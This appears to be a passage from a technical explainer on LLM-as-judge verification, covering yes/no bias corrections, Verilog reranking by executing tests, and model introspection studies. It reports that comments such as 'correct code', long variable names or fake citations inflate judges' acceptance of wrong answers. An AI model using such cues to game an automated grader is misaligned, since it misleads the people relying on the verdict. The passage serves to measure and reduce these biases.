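| Questions | Version | Uncorrected | Content-free baseline | Labelled baseline |
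|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic | Instruction-trained | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Reading comprehension | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension | Instruction-trained | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things | Base | 79.0% | +6.9 | +8.0 |
| Properties of things | Instruction-trained | 86.3% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Both corrections helped the base model most, because it leaned more strongly toward one answer. The correct answers to the labelled questions must be half "yes" and half "no". If 80% of them were "yes", a higher average for "yes" would be partly justified, and subtracting it would make the judge too strict.

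A baseline usually works less well outside the setting in which the developer measured it. When Bhatt and Ivanova reused one with another prompt format or model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. With a new set of questions, it did so in 22% of cases.

Both baselines are the same for every candidate in a task, so they help with thresholds and weighted votes but can't change which candidate best-of-N returns. If the model's bias toward yes or no varies between candidates, the developer needs a correction that uses each candidate's text, such as asking both whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect.

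### Candidates that look better than they are

Asking both "Is it correct?" and "Is it incorrect?" doesn't help if the candidate's style leads the model to judge the candidate correct. The model will then answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and the two answers agree.

Computer code is a good place to measure this, because a comment or a variable name can change without affecting what the program does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 programming problems in each of five languages. They removed the comments, then made changes that left the programs' behaviour intact. The judges reasoned before their verdicts. For Python, two of them accepted these shares of the solutions:

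| Change | GPT-4o: correct | GPT-4o: wrong | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct | Gemini 2.0 Flash: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Long random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 76.0% | 32.2% |
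| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 68.8% | 23.5% |

An uninformative comment raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 12 points. If only some candidates contain such a comment, it can determine which one is chosen. Even if all of them contain it, the verdict is worse at separating correct candidates from incorrect ones, because the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate falls from 2.3 to 1.9. An unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient, so a developer can't assume that padding always helps a candidate.

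The length of variable names alone also affected the verdict. Names of only two characters made judges more lenient, and longer names increased the effect. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may be less susceptible.

Features of ordinary prose that can bias the verdict include length, confident tone and formatting. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes tests that add either invented citations and scholarly jargon or neat equations and step headings to a wrong answer, while leaving the correct answer in plain text. Its remedies either warn the judge about the bias in advance or have the judge or a separate critic comment on the first judgement before a second one. A developer can build a similar test by reformatting candidates known to be wrong and measuring how much their log-odds change.

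For code, a program can strip the comments and rename the variables uniformly before the judge reads it, so that candidates differing only in these respects become identical. This changes the candidate's text, so the judge can't reuse the cache from when the model wrote it, and it deletes comments that would have helped. In experiments by Moon and colleagues, judges remained biased even when told to write test cases first, perhaps because they only imagined the results of the tests.

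### Running the code

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, had programs run the tests for real. Verilog is a language for designing digital circuits, and models have seen much less of it than of Python. Nine models wrote ten candidates for each of 156 problems, and several methods tried to pick a correct one:

| Method | Problems solved |
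|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 53.99% |
| Best existing yes-or-no judge | 58.47% |
| Running tests written by GPT-5 | 59.19% |
| New judge trained on Verilog | 62.77% |
| New judge combined with running tests | 65.10% |
| Perfect selection | 71.30% |

The best existing method, which ran the candidates instead of asking for a verdict, reached 59.19% and achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

The verdicts sometimes differed between circuits that did the same thing. In one example, two counters produced identical signals, but the judge praised one for its design and faulted the other for possible timing problems. The researchers took pairs of candidates that passed every official test for the same problem. Their own trained judge, which gave each candidate three verdicts, scored the two differently in 15.3% of pairs. Even exact copies got different scores in 5.2% of pairs, which must be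 sampling noise. The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from how the code was written, although the judge may occasionally have spotted a real fault that the tests missed. On 5.7% of the problems with at least one correct candidate, a wrong candidate scored higher than every correct one.

The remedy is to make candidates that behave alike share a score. A model writes tests from the task description alone, and the program runs every candidate on them. Candidates with the same pattern of passes and failures form a group, which gets:

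group score = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest judge score in the group

Suppose two candidates pass the same four of five tests, and the judge accepts the first in all three verdicts but the second in only one. Both get 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88. The program picks the best group and returns the member the judge rated highest.

Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from training the judge. Adding the generated tests raised accuracy by another 2.3 points, and by 5.2 points on a second, smaller benchmark. The tests rejected 47% of the correct candidates and accepted 13% of the wrong ones, so the method uses their results only as part of the score instead of discarding every candidate that fails.

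Including the test results in the judge's prompt also lowered accuracy, from 65.1% to 60.6%. The judge then tended to approve answers that had passed and reject those that had failed, so its verdict added little to the test results.

### Does the verdict reflect what the model "knows"?

When a model says that its answer is correct, it may seem to be reporting how sure it was when it wrote the answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether models can report on their own probabilities in this way, using grammar. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

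- direct: log-probability of sentence 1 − log-probability of sentence 2
- by asking: log-odds of the reply that favours sentence 1, after a question about which is better or whether each is acceptable

Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they often failed on different pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each method were right on 85% of pairs, for example, a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 81% of pairs, compared with 74.5% by chance.

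A model's replies also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. A second experiment, on predicting the next word in a text, gave the same result. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own probabilities.

The yes probability is therefore better seen as a new judgement about the text than as a measure of the candidate's likelihood. Each can contain information the other lacks, so both are worth testing as scores. If the result for grammar also holds for correctness, a closely related model should judge the answers about as well as the model that wrote them.

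Asking a model to state its confidence as a figure is no more direct. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models sort search results by relevance and state how good their ranking was. Most of the stated figures were above 0.8, usually well above the true quality. Agreement among 20 sampled rankings was a more useful guide, although a model can make the same mistake every time. Training on rankings of known quality made the stated figures more accurate.
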